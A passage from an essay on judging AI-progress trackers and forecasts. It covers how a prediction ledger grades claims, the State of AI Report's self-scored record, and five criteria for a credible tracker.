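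The ledger's records are much better than its sample. Each prediction has a written grading rule, archived evidence and a history of changes to the verdict, and two language models check the verdicts blind. Readers can use these records to dispute a grade. For example, Hinton's forecast about radiologists counts as a miss because the number of radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, although his quoted claim was about how well deep learning would perform.

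The one hit is credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet against Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. But the bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was more likely than Christiano did. With good enough odds, he could have made it while thinking that AI would probably fail.

The State of AI Report avoids the selection problem by grading all of its own predictions. Each edition makes about ten for the next 12 months, and the following edition marks them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. The authors mark their own work, but they publish their reasons. The success rate is hard to judge because the predictions don't include probabilities. It would be excellent if the authors had given each prediction a 20% chance, but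 poor if they had given each one 90%.

### What to demand of a tracker

A reader should want at least the following before letting a tracker affect an estimate:

1. A milestone defined in advance, with any later change to the definition marked.
2. A number with a stated meaning, such as the probability of arrival by a date, or the share of a published checklist with a weight for each item.
3. A rule for what moves the number, including what would move it back.
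4. A way of choosing experts that doesn't depend on what they predict, and a link to the original wording and date of each statement.
5. All past readings, with a score for every prediction that has come due.

No tracker in the table meets all five criteria. One that fails the second or third can still be a useful source of links. Thompson's log, for example, is a convenient history of AI and robotics since 2020. He could easily add a forecast by keeping his 99% and publishing next to it the probability that a robot will assemble a piece of IKEA furniture in an unfamiliar home by the end of 2027. If he thinks that is imminent, the probability should be high, and in January 2028 anyone could check the forecast against what happened.
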